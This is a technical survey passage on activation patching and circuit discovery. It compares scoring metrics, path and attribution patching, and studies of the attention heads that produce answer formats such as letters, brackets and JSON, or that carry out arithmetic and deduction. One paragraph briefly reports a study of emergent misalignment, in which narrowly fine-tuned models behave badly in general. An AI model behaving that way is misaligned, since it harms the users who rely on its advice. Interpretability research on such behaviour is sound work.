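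Logit difference can also produce false positives. Suppose a patch damages the model so badly that it gives both answers equal logits. The logit difference rises from −1.0 to 0, and with a clean value of 3.0 the patch scores 0.25 without restoring any reasoning. Looking at the two logits separately usually reveals this, because the wrong answer's logit falls while the right answer's does not rise.

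The third option, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the patched run's whole output distribution with the clean run's. For a clean distribution P and a patched distribution Q, it is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q), which is zero when the two are identical. Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable choice for finding circuits. It is useful when there is no obvious wrong answer to compare with, but it measures every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task. In a format experiment, it would combine a change in format from "{" to "<" with a change in the answer from 29 to 31, unless the prompts separated the two.

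Multiple-choice questions let us measure the two kinds of effect separately. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) takes the change in the correct letter's logit and subtracts the average change over all four letters. If a patch raises the correct letter's logit by 3 and the others by 2 each, the average change is 2.25, and the remaining 0.75 reflects the content of the answer. Comparing the average change with the change for tokens that are not answer letters would indicate how much the patch promotes the letter format.

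### Denoising and noising

The procedure described so far, denoising, puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The same formula scores both. If noising a head lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 2.0, the score is (2.0 + 1.0) / 4.0 = 0.75, so the head's corrupted output removed a quarter of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

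A score near 1 therefore marks an important head in denoising, but a head the model can do without in noising. Some studies instead report the change in the metric. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) does this with noising, so negative scores mark heads that help. A reader has to check the convention before concluding that a head with a negative score suppresses anything.

Researchers should run both tests, since the results can disagree, for example when a second head can do the same job. They should also state which run counts as clean. In a search for format heads, the JSON run is clean because it shows the behaviour of interest. In an attempt to repair reasoning that fails under JSON, the clean run is the one that outputs the correct answer as a bare number, and denoising means patching its activations into the JSON run.

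### Path patching

An ordinary patch changes everything downstream of the component. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) illustrates this with three nodes, where A affects B both directly and through C. Patching A therefore measures both effects together. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher changes only the value that passes directly from A to B. Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called path patching, in 2022.

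Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a format head in layer 8 interferes with a reasoning head in layer 12. The researcher runs the clean prompt with the format head's output replaced by its corrupted version, holds the other components at their clean values, and records the reasoning head's output. A second clean run replaces only the reasoning head's output with this recording. Any change in the answer comes from the format head's effect on the reasoning head. The suppression hypothesis is about this kind of connection, which patching single heads cannot isolate.

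Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths through a network. Their simplest example has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the running stream. For an input x, the final output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each path, so a single path can be tested by corrupting its copy of the input and leaving the other three clean. When this method was used to check a standard account of how a small transformer repeats phrases from earlier in a text, the paths named in the account explained only 28% of the effect. Adding paths through more heads raised this to 49%. A plausible account of which heads pass information to each other can therefore leave out much of what happens.

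Some studies hold the other components fixed, but Nguyen, Dang and Inoue let them change in response to the patch. Their scores therefore include signals that travel from one head to another through a third, so they describe their results as dependencies between heads and do not claim direct connections.

### Attribution patching

Testing every connection is slow because even GPT-2 Small, an early model, has 32,491 connections between components. An automated search called ACDC works backwards from the output, patches each connection and removes those whose effect falls below a threshold (Barez et al.). *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about five hours for a single prompt on GPT-2 Large, whereas attribution methods took less than ten seconds.

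Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how much a small change in an activation would change the result. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies it to connections, as edge attribution patching (EAP). Write a for the sending component's clean output, a′ for its corrupted output, and g for the gradient of the loss at the receiving component's input. The loss can simply be the negative of the logit difference. Then

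EAP score = (a′ − a) · g

This estimates how much the loss would rise if the connection carried the corrupted signal. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the connections. However, the estimate assumes that the effect is linear, and it fails if the gradient is near zero at the clean input.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts:

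EAP-IG score = (a′ − a) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Here gₖ is the gradient when the model runs on the input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), where x and x′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough.

For example, suppose an activation is 0 in the clean run and 3 in the corrupted run, and the loss is zero until the activation passes 1, then rises one for one. Corrupting the activation raises the loss by 2, but the gradient at the clean value is 0, so EAP scores the connection 3 × 0 = 0 and misses it. If the activation moves evenly between its two values, the five blends put it at 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0. The gradients there are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.6, so EAP-IG gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Averaging gradients over the blends also makes KL divergence usable as the loss. At the clean input, the divergence from the clean output and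 its gradient are both zero, so plain EAP would score every connection at 0.

Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of the clean–corrupted gap that a circuit recovers when everything outside it is corrupted. Across six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. But when real patching and EAP-IG both used logit difference on the name task, the circuits based on real patching soon passed 0.8, while EAP-IG's levelled off at about 0.6. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors with brackets in code, tried gradient estimates first but returned to real patching because the estimated circuits were not faithful enough. It makes sense to use EAP-IG to shortlist components and then patch them directly.

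Many automated searches also add up each connection's scores over all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors this causes. A connection that helps strongly at one position and hurts equally at another gets a total of zero, and a connection with a tiny effect at every position can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. In the name task, cancellation alone changed 17% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 4% between different samples of the data.

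Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), developed by Haklay and colleagues, scores each position separately. It also scores the links between positions by estimating the effect of giving a head a corrupted query, key or value vector from a particular token. On a task about dates, PEAP's circuits were about as faithful as position-blind ones, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. For prompts of different lengths, PEAP groups tokens by role, so that "war" in one sentence corresponds to "Black Plague" in another. Scoring positions separately is useful for format experiments because the same head might attend to "19" at one position and "JSON" at another, and a position-blind search would show only that the head matters.

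### Answers longer than one token

A single-token metric suits a reply that the model produces in one step, such as a letter or a digit. It can miss differences between longer numbers. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, as Qwen3's does, the first token distinguishes 29 from 31 but not from 27. For ratings, Feldhus and colleagues used the expected rating, which weights each possible rating by its probability. If a model gives 60% to a rating of 3 and 40% to a rating of 4, the expected rating is 3.4. This metric can therefore detect a partial shift in probability even if the most likely rating stays the same.

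With JSON, the first brace indicates whether the model has started an object, but not whether it will name the right field or close the object properly. With a long derivation, the decisive mistake could occur in any step. A common remedy is teacher forcing, in which the researcher supplies a fixed reply and records the probability that the model gives each token in turn. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read bar charts, adds the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole answer:

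S(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token T)

Each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The difference between S for the right answer and S for the wrong one replaces the logit difference in the normalised score. {"answer": 29} and {"answer": 31} begin with the same tokens, which cancel out, so the difference comes almost entirely from the number. To measure the format instead, a researcher could compare the same answer written in JSON and in XML.

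For derivations, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue measured only the tokens where the model had a real choice. They found that models were usually confident about syntax and least confident when choosing a premise, deciding whether to stop adding premises, or choosing a rule. They therefore supplied the reasoning up to one of these points and measured the logit difference there. An equivalent test for the baker example would supply the text up to "48 − 19 =" and compare the possible results. It would test only the subtraction, since the supplied text already contains the product.

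Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, offers two versions of KL divergence for cases where many tokens matter. The next-token version supplies the correct text so far, measures the divergence at each position and adds up the results. It takes little compute but ignores how one error leads to others. The joint version compares distributions over entire replies, so it includes these effects. It requires averaging over the many replies the model might write, so in practice researchers have to approximate it.

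Some behaviours have no fixed reply to score. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies models that behave badly in general after training on narrow harmful advice. It ranks heads by their effect on a direction in activation space associated with the bad behaviour, then replaces the selected heads' activations and examines the text the model generates. A direction that separates JSON requests from XML requests could be used to rank heads here. Whatever metric is used to find the heads, the researcher should finish by letting the patched model write complete replies, because a patch can make a supplied reply more probable without changing what the model writes. The researcher can then check whether the JSON parses and whether the answer is right.

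## Finding the heads that produce a required format

Multiple choice is the easiest format to study because the whole reply is one letter. Suppose the baker's problem lists 27, 29, 31 and 33 as options A to D. The model has to find the right answer, 29, and then give its letter, B. A model can have some ability to identify the right answer but still fail to give its letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 26% on exam questions, about chance, when it had to give the letter. It scored 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options' texts instead. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text.

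### Heads that name the letter

The researchers then looked for the parts of Chinchilla 70B that directly raise the right letter's logit. For every attention head and MLP block, they calculated how much its output added to the logits of A, B, C and D, and subtracted the average of the four. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, 45 supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the right letter, 32 of them heads. When the researchers patched in the outputs of all 45 from a prompt with a different right answer, the model gave that answer with most of its usual accuracy.

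The correct-letter heads are the most informative of these. They attend from the last token of the prompt to the label of the right option and copy that label to the output. They depend on earlier heads, called content gatherers, which attend from the last token to the text of the right option. In the baker's problem, a content gatherer would attend to "29", and a correct-letter head would use that information to attend to "B". Among the rest of the 32 heads, some attend to all four letters about equally, some always attend to the same letter, and some seem to amplify the output of earlier components.

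Correct-letter heads seem to find the label partly by its place in the list. The researchers compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads less effective, and in that space, labels at the same place in the list pointed in similar directions. But the heads are also partly specialised for the labels A to D. When random letters replaced these labels, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the negative log probability of the right letter), and when numbers replaced them, Chinchilla did the task badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

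Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a similar division of labour in smaller open models. They kept the question and options the same but moved the correct option, so the answer was A in one prompt and B in the other. Then they patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching before layer 22 had little effect on the answer, while patching at layer 24 was decisive. When they patched the attention heads separately, a single head in layer 24 accounted for the effect. The answer letter's logit rose most in layers 26 and 29, so the model had selected an answer a few layers before that answer was visible as a preferred token.

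Olmo needed more layers to settle on unusual labels. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, it first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29. Layer 29 was also decisive when Wiegreffe and colleagues changed the labels from letters to numbers but kept the right option in the same position. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the right option and layer 29 encodes its label.

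Wiegreffe and colleagues separated knowledge from format by using questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" All the models could name the colour when asked directly, but some could not reliably give its letter when the question was multiple choice. An early version of Olmo 7B went from near chance to nearly 100% on the multiple-choice version between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Trouble with the format can therefore lower a model's score even when its reasoning is sound.

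However, these experiments can't identify what makes a model answer with a letter at all. Both prompts in each pair ask for a letter, and subtracting the average cancels anything that raises all four letters equally. To find the heads responsible, a researcher would have to contrast a prompt that asks for a letter with one that asks for the number 29.

Wiegreffe and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They measured how much each head in Olmo raised the combined logits of the four answer letters, and how much it favoured the right letter over the others. In each layer, between one and four of the 32 heads had a noticeable effect on any letter, and these were mostly the same heads that distinguished between the letters. The MLP blocks raised all four letters without favouring the right one. So at the output, some heads seem to contribute to both the format and the choice of answer, while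 the MLP blocks contribute mainly to the format. This analysis covers only direct contributions, and it doesn't show that the two functions interfere with each other in the shared heads.

### Deciding first, then binding

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied when a model chooses an option and when it attaches a letter to that choice, a step called binding. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 school science questions and 100 simple questions about colours. They mainly used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from the residual stream.

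The first set of probes read the newline after each option and predicted whether that option was correct. The researchers trained the probes on science questions and applied them to the colour questions without retraining. The probes picked out the right colour every time in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and layers 20 to 35 of Qwen. So the models seem to mark each option as right or wrong while processing the list.

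Another set of probes predicted which of the four options the model had selected. To test whether these predictions depended on the option's letter or its position, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels but left the options in their original order. In the baker's problem, 29 would still come second but might now have the label D. Just after the last option, probes in the middle layers could still predict that the model had selected the second option, but probes in no layer could predict its new letter. Close to the point where the model answers, probes in the late layers could predict the letter but no longer the position.

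A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also patched activations, changing only the part of the residual stream that a probe reads. They normalised the scores in the usual way, using only the logit of the clean run's letter.

Suppose the right answer, 29, is option B in the clean prompt, and the corrupted prompt swaps the labels of 27 and 29, making A correct. Copying the "right option" mark by letter puts it on 27, which is now labeled B. Copying by letter scored 0.87 in Llama and 0.45 in Qwen, and 0.75 and 0.38 when the options' contents moved instead of their labels. Copying the mark by content scored between −0.28 and 0.05. Wong and colleagues conclude that the mark is tied to the letter, but the results also fit a simpler account, in which the model marks an option as right and then outputs its letter. In the corrupted prompt, 29 already carries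 the mark, so copying it by content changes almost nothing.

Patching the record of the overall winner just after the last option had almost no effect. The same kind of patch worked only near the end of the prompt, mainly at the opening bracket before the answer letter, where its score exceeded 1. So the model does record the winner early, but that record may not determine the answer. The model could instead return to the marks on the individual options when it answers. Alternatively, the patch may have covered too little of the relevant signal.

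On this account, a letter format could cause a wrong answer by leading the model to choose the wrong option, or to choose 29 but attach the wrong letter. Only the first would be a failure of reasoning. Wong and colleagues patched the residual stream and left attention heads to future work, so they do not identify which heads perform each step. Chinchilla's content gatherers and correct-letter heads are natural candidates, but Chinchilla is a much larger model.

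### Heads that track quotation marks and brackets

A model that writes JSON must keep track of which quotation marks and brackets are open so that it can close them. The most complete accounts of how models do this come from small models built to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

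One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), links one weight in this circuit to colons and quotation marks in JSON and Python dictionaries.

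In another of these models, the task was to close a flat list with one square bracket and a nested list with two, which requires counting the open brackets. A head in layer 2 averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a head in layer 4 promotes the double bracket if the average is high enough. Suppose each open bracket contributes 1 and every other token 0. Among 20 tokens, two open brackets average 0.1 and one averages 0.05. But two among 60 tokens average only about 0.03, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket, as if it were flat.

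Gao and colleagues tested this, and the model closed long nested lists with a single bracket, as predicted. Unmatched brackets in a code comment made it close a flat list with two brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they may count similarly. It is less clear how far this extends to large models, which Gao and colleagues do not expect their method to explain fully.

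*Failure by Interference* examined seven ordinary models with up to 7 billion parameters. The prompts were unfinished lines of Python that needed one to four closing parentheses, and the tokenizers had a single token for each number of parentheses. The researchers checked which of these four tokens each head's direct contribution favoured. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70% accurate for just one of the four tokens, six for two, and one for all four. That last head, in layer 30, attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open. It was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96% accuracy.

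The interference in the paper's title is between reliable and unreliable bracket components, not between format and reasoning. Amplifying the output of GPT-2 XL's ten most reliable heads raised its accuracy on prompts with three or four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. When the researchers amplified the 20 best bracket heads in three larger models, scores on a general coding test went from 30.5% to 29.9%, from 11.6% to 17.1% and from 10.4% to 11.0%. This is some evidence that strengthening format heads does little or no harm to a model's ability to solve coding problems, although amplifying up to 60 bracket heads lowered two of the models' scores by 1 to 1.5 points.

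A list of important heads may also be only one of several possible lists. In Pythia-6.9b, the researchers amplified two non-overlapping sets of four heads, one chosen by direct contribution and the other by patching. Amplifying either set alone raised accuracy to about 100%. If a format circuit is this redundant, a search could miss some of the heads that the format circuit shares with a reasoning circuit.

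Other evidence comes from specialised models. *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023) reports that some of the most important heads in transformers trained on recursive tasks track brackets. In *SMolLM*, Jindal and Ju (2026) trained very small models to write molecules as strings of text, in which parentheses mark branches. Each model runs the same block of weights eight times per token. In the model with 206,000 parameters, removing one head from the first pass raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points and left other kinds of error unchanged. In a model with 53,000 parameters, handling brackets depended on several heads.

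Jindal and Ju also removed the whole first pass from the larger model, and bracket errors stayed at their normal level. They take this as a sign that the damage is specific to the one head. But the removed pass included that head, so the model can evidently balance brackets without the head's contribution in that pass. The remaining passes may balance the brackets when the first is absent, whereas removing only the head may leave them with a misleading signal. Ablating a head can therefore cause errors even if the model could do without that head.

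Closing a bracket is only a small part of following a JSON request. The model also has to open the object because the prompt asked for one, copy the right field names and put each value in its place. There appear to be very few circuit studies of these steps, or of Markdown formatting, in general-purpose models. The nearest evidence comes from judging tasks, where Feldhus and colleagues found components in late layers that are specific to each answer format.

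### Constraints on a whole reply

For some format requests, no single token determines whether the reply complies. A reply that must avoid commas can fail at any word, and a 300-word minimum can't be checked until the reply ends. IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction, therefore uses a program to check the finished text. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking mode on and off, keeping each model's weights and the user prompts the same.

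Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts passed in one mode and failed in the other. Thinking helped with five types of instruction that require planning, such as reaching a word count or using a letter a limited number of times. It hurt nine types that require exact form, such as avoiding commas or ending with a given phrase. It had no stable effect on the other 11, including JSON format.

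Senthil Kumar chose these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern needed testing on other models. Four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family showed the same split, gaining 11 to 20 points on planning and losing 5 to 10 on exact form. Reply length explains much of the loss. In Qwen3, thinking lowered scores on exact-form instructions by 8.5 points overall, but by only about 2 points among pairs of replies with similar lengths.

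Thinking about a constraint did not guarantee meeting it. In one case, Qwen3-4B had to write a rubric with fewer than six uses of the letter "i". It counted the letter word by word in its reasoning and noted at the end of its reply that the total was five, but the reply contained 69.

Senthil Kumar then used activation patching on 215 flipped constraints in four of the models. Each patch copied the output of one layer's attention or MLP block from the passing run into the failing run, at every token position the two prompts shared. The model then wrote a complete new reply, and the program checked whether it met the constraint. Of the 156 exact-form failures, 52% were restored by at least one patch, compared with 31% of the 59 planning failures. The table gives the average percentage restored across all layers, with residual-stream patches for comparison.

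| Model | Type of failure | Attention | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Planning | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.2 |
| | Exact form | 31.4 | 31.9 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Planning | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| | Exact form | 58.3 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Planning | 18.9 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
| | Exact form | 37.4 | 37.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Planning | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| | Exact form | 43.5 | 43.4 | 44.4 |

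The two groups were patched in opposite directions. The planning failures occurred with thinking off and received activations from a run with thinking on, while the exact-form failures occurred with thinking on and received activations from a run with thinking off. The patch also covered only the prompt, so if a planning constraint succeeded because the model wrote out a plan after the prompt, the patch could not transfer that plan. Senthil Kumar therefore treats the result as a difference in how often each kind of failure can be recovered, not as a direct comparison.

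The experiment also doesn't locate any heads, because each attention patch replaced the combined output of all the heads in a layer, at all the shared positions at once. No layer stood out, and the advantage for exact-form failures was about the same at every depth.

The patches may also have carried no information. Qwen3 turns thinking off by adding an empty thinking block after the user's prompt. The two prompts are identical up to that point, so the activations at the shared positions should match, apart from rounding, and the patch would replace each activation with a near-exact copy of itself.

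Replies could still change, because a tiny rounding difference can alter one word and then everything after it. This would explain why the choice of component or layer to patch made almost no difference. Where any patch restored a constraint, more than three-quarters of the attention and MLP patches did, as expected if the failing prompt often passed when rerun. Senthil Kumar does not report the obvious control, which is to rerun the failing prompts without a patch. Without this control, the restoration rates are weak evidence about where these models represent format constraints.

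Another approach is to look for features of the residual stream that represent an instruction. In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They compared 800 pairs of prompts, one with an instruction and one without, and ranked features by how often the instruction activated them. To avoid features tied to one wording, they phrased each instruction in six ways, some of them in other languages. One feature in Gemma-2-2b responded to the names of languages and to words such as "translated".

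He and colleagues then added the top 15 features to the residual stream to make models follow an instruction. In one comparison, 23% of the outputs followed it fully and 64% met a looser standard. They tested instructions to include a keyword, summarise or translate, but not to reply in JSON. Finding a feature also doesn't identify the heads that produce it, because many heads can contribute to the same feature. But if researchers found a feature for "reply in JSON", they could patch heads one at a time to see which ones activate it.

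## Finding the heads that carry out reasoning

"Reasoning" includes too many activities to study with a single search. To solve the baker's problem, a model has to process the story, select the right operations, multiply 4 by 12, and subtract 19 from the result. Patching between a prompt with 19 and one with 17 shows how the model handles a quantity, but not how it selects subtraction when the story says that rolls were sold.

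In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) reduced Llama-3-8B to a small subgraph that kept 98.7% of the full model's correct answers on bare subtraction prompts. When the subtraction was posed as a story in which John gives away some of his cookies, the full model was right 99.4% of the time, but the subgraph kept only 2% of those correct answers. The subgraph presumably lacked the components that turn the story into a subtraction.

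Even simple arithmetic operations can use partly different attention heads. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) needed six heads in Llama-3-8B to account for addition, six for subtraction, six for division and 20 for multiplication. Only three heads were in all four sets. So before looking for a reasoning circuit, a researcher has to specify the operation, how the problem is worded and whether the model may write out its steps.

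### Arithmetic in a single run

The simplest case is a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", which the model completes with one token. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) found that the first MLP block processes each number at its own position. Attention in the middle layers then carries the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP blocks in the middle and late layers produce the result.

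Nikankin and colleagues identified the heads on this route. They ran Llama-3-8B on prompts that it answers correctly and replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation from another randomly chosen prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". Few heads had much effect, and only three mattered for every operation. One in layer 16 attends to the first number, one in layer 15 to the second and one in layer 2 to the operator. Each copies information from that position to the last token. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) likewise separates operand heads from operator heads.

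The MLP blocks do the calculating, apparently by combining many rules of thumb. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logit of the right answer, 158, as do other neurons that respond to different patterns. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. A search limited to attention heads would therefore find the heads that pass the numbers along but miss most of the arithmetic.

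The full circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, but Nikankin and colleagues measured this differently from the studies described earlier. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation over all their arithmetic prompts. Those averages still contain whatever the prompts have in common, including any signal that the reply should be a number, so the circuit can score 0.96 without including the components that determine the form of the answer.

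Mamidanna and colleagues used a similar average to find out when the model needs the actual numbers. For sums of three numbers, they replaced the residual stream at each token with its average over prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. Llama-3-8B still added correctly when they did this through its first 15 layers, almost half of the total. The last token then needed to attend to the other tokens in only two layers, 15 and 16. The rest of the calculation could take place at the last token alone, and the stripped-down model kept 99.5% of the full model's correct answers.

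Those two layers have 64 heads, and removing the 59 least important left accuracy at 95.5%. Three of the remaining five attend to the first, second and third numbers. Nikankin and colleagues had already identified two of these three as number-carrying heads by patching, which makes both results more convincing. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also finds that a few attention layers bring the numbers to the last token in Llama 3 70B and Olmo 2 7B. The pattern is less clear in the older models Pythia and GPT-J, where the best subgraphs kept 44% to 79% of correct answers.

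This gives researchers a small set of heads to examine when testing whether format requests interfere with reasoning. If a JSON request disrupts arithmetic that the model does in a single run, one likely place for the disruption is the few heads that have to attend to the numbers and not to the words of the request.

The baker's problem takes two operations, so the model might also have to work out 48 without writing it. In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such intermediate results in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They copied activations into an expression made only of zeros and checked which number the model produced. For some expressions, the intermediate result could be read at the last token from around layer 31 and faded as the final result grew stronger. So a model that replies with only a JSON value may still compute 48 on the way to 29. The intermediate result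 did not appear at earlier tokens, which suggests the model doesn't solve the expression piece by piece as it reads.

Li and colleagues used EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, to estimate the importance of connections separately at each token position. The top 1% of connections recovered 85% of the model's performance on average. Expressions with the same kind of operation tended to use the same heads. Addition and subtraction formed one group, multiplication another and division a third.

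### When a patch changes the text

Written reasoning is harder to study. Suppose a patch makes the model write that 4 times 12 is 46, and the model then subtracts 19 and answers 27. The final answer has changed, but the heads that handled the subtraction worked correctly on the wrong number in the text. The patched head might have carried the quantities, or it might only have made a different word more likely at that point. Over hundreds of tokens, even a trivial change of wording can lead to a different method, so a change in the final answer is weak evidence about what the patched head does.

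Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, illustrate the problem with a search for heads that make models solve more mathematics problems. They asked for direct answers, marked them, and averaged each head's activation at the end of the prompt separately for right and wrong answers. The difference between the two averages is the head's correctness direction. Many heads have one, but a head can reflect whether the model will be right without affecting the answer. The researchers therefore scored each head by its predicted effect on the model's first word:

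score = u · δ

Here δ is what the head would add to the residual stream if its activation moved one standard deviation along its correctness direction. The vector u points towards first words that are more common in correct replies than in wrong ones. They selected the eight heads with the highest scores in a narrow band of late layers and pushed each one's activation along its correctness direction while the model replied.

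The intervention raised accuracy on GSM8K from 66.8% to 83.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 76.2% to 89.8% in Qwen3-4B. The controls show that the choice of heads and direction mattered. On MATH-500, Llama scored 40.8% without the intervention and 45.0% with it. Pushing random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and pushing the selected heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. On GSM8K, reversing the direction lowered Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 46.8%, while pushing a single head raised accuracy to 75.1%.

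It is less clear that these heads reason. Correct replies often began with "To", as in "To find the total", whereas wrong ones often began with a dollar sign. The intervention made the models start a short derivation, and Llama's replies to GSM8K grew from an average of 93 tokens to 143. In Llama, the best band was the last layer alone. No later head can use the output of these heads, so they can affect the calculation only through the words the model produces. They seem to influence whether the model states an answer or works it out, which makes them closer to format heads than to the heads that carry numbers. A simple check would be to begin the reply with "To" without intervening on the heads.

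Researchers can limit the problem by using teacher forcing to fix the trace, meaning the written reasoning. The patch then can't change the words that follow, but the experiment no longer tests what the model would have written by itself. They can also patch at only one step. Senthil Kumar patched only the first pass over the prompt, because copying stored activations onto every new token would have corrupted the reply. Patching one step keeps the intervention small, although its effects still spread through the text.

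Replies of different lengths are also hard to align. Sun suggests sampling a reply from the model and padding the original input to the same length, so the positions line up even when there is no correct reply to compare with.

### Heads that choose the next step in a deduction

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue study deductive traces that follow a set format. Each problem lists facts, such as "M is true", and rules, such as "If M then N", and asks whether a certain letter is true. The prompt includes worked examples that show how to write each step. In each step, the model selects one or two known facts as premises, applies a rule to them and adds the conclusion to its list of facts.

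The researchers corrupted the prompts in five ways to test the three decisions that each step involves:

| What changes in the corrupted prompt | Decision affected |
|---|---|
| A known fact | Which premise to use |
| The conditions of two rules | Whether to stop adding premises |
| The content of a rule | Which rule to apply |
| The premise already selected in the step | Which rule to apply |
| The order in which the worked examples explore the rules | Which premise to use |

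The clean and corrupted texts had the same format and length. The researchers then searched for reading heads at the changed text and for decision heads just before each choice.

A few heads had most of the effect on each decision. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers patched the top 30 heads for each decision, about 3% of the total, on a new set of problems. This restored nearly all of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs for choosing premises and rules, and between 60% and 85% of it for stopping. Patching the same proportion of heads gave similar results in the other models. In Llama, patching just one head restored over 30% of the gap for choosing a rule, perhaps because the model has already written the premise by then and few rules fit it.

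The reading heads were in earlier layers, and patching them restored much less, except for those that read the premise already selected. Several heads probably carry the same facts, so corrupting some of them leaves the facts available from others. Heads that track the order of exploration had weaker effects and varied more between models.

The researchers wrote the trace in three ways, one in a compact symbolic notation and two in English sentences, and ranked the heads again for each. At least three of the top five heads stayed the same for all ten reading and decision roles in Llama, and for seven of the ten in Qwen3-8B. Among the top 27, the heads that choose premises and rules mostly overlapped by 80 to 100%, but most groups of reading heads overlapped by only 40 to 70%. All three versions go through the same steps in the same order, so this stability doesn't show that the heads would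 do the same work in a JSON reply or in a reply with no written steps.

In a second experiment, which bears more directly on format, the researchers set the most important reading and decision heads (about 3% of all heads) to zero and let the models write whole replies. Accuracy on the individual reasoning steps fell almost to zero, while removing random heads from the same layers did far less damage. On two established logic benchmarks, the model phi-4 scored 35% and 41%, close to chance, but its replies still had a valid format. In one example, the model kept copying each new conclusion into its list of facts, although the conclusions were wrong.

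So these models can lose much of their ability to reason and still produce the required format. We would expect this if the format heads were mostly separate from the reasoning heads, but the study did not test the reverse by finding and removing the format heads. The models could also copy the layout from the worked examples, which is easier than following a written instruction. Removing the reasoning heads also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, so their role isn't limited to deduction.

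Ablation is popular for long replies because it doesn't require two aligned traces. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses it in place of patching. It compares models before and after reasoning training, then zeroes five to ten of the heads that became important. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) removes heads one after another and finds that accuracy falls faster when it starts with the heads it classes as combining information rather than those it classes as preserving it. However, ablating a head can also change an early word and spoil everything after it, so ablation doesn't solve the problem of long traces.

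### Moving written reasoning into a direct answer

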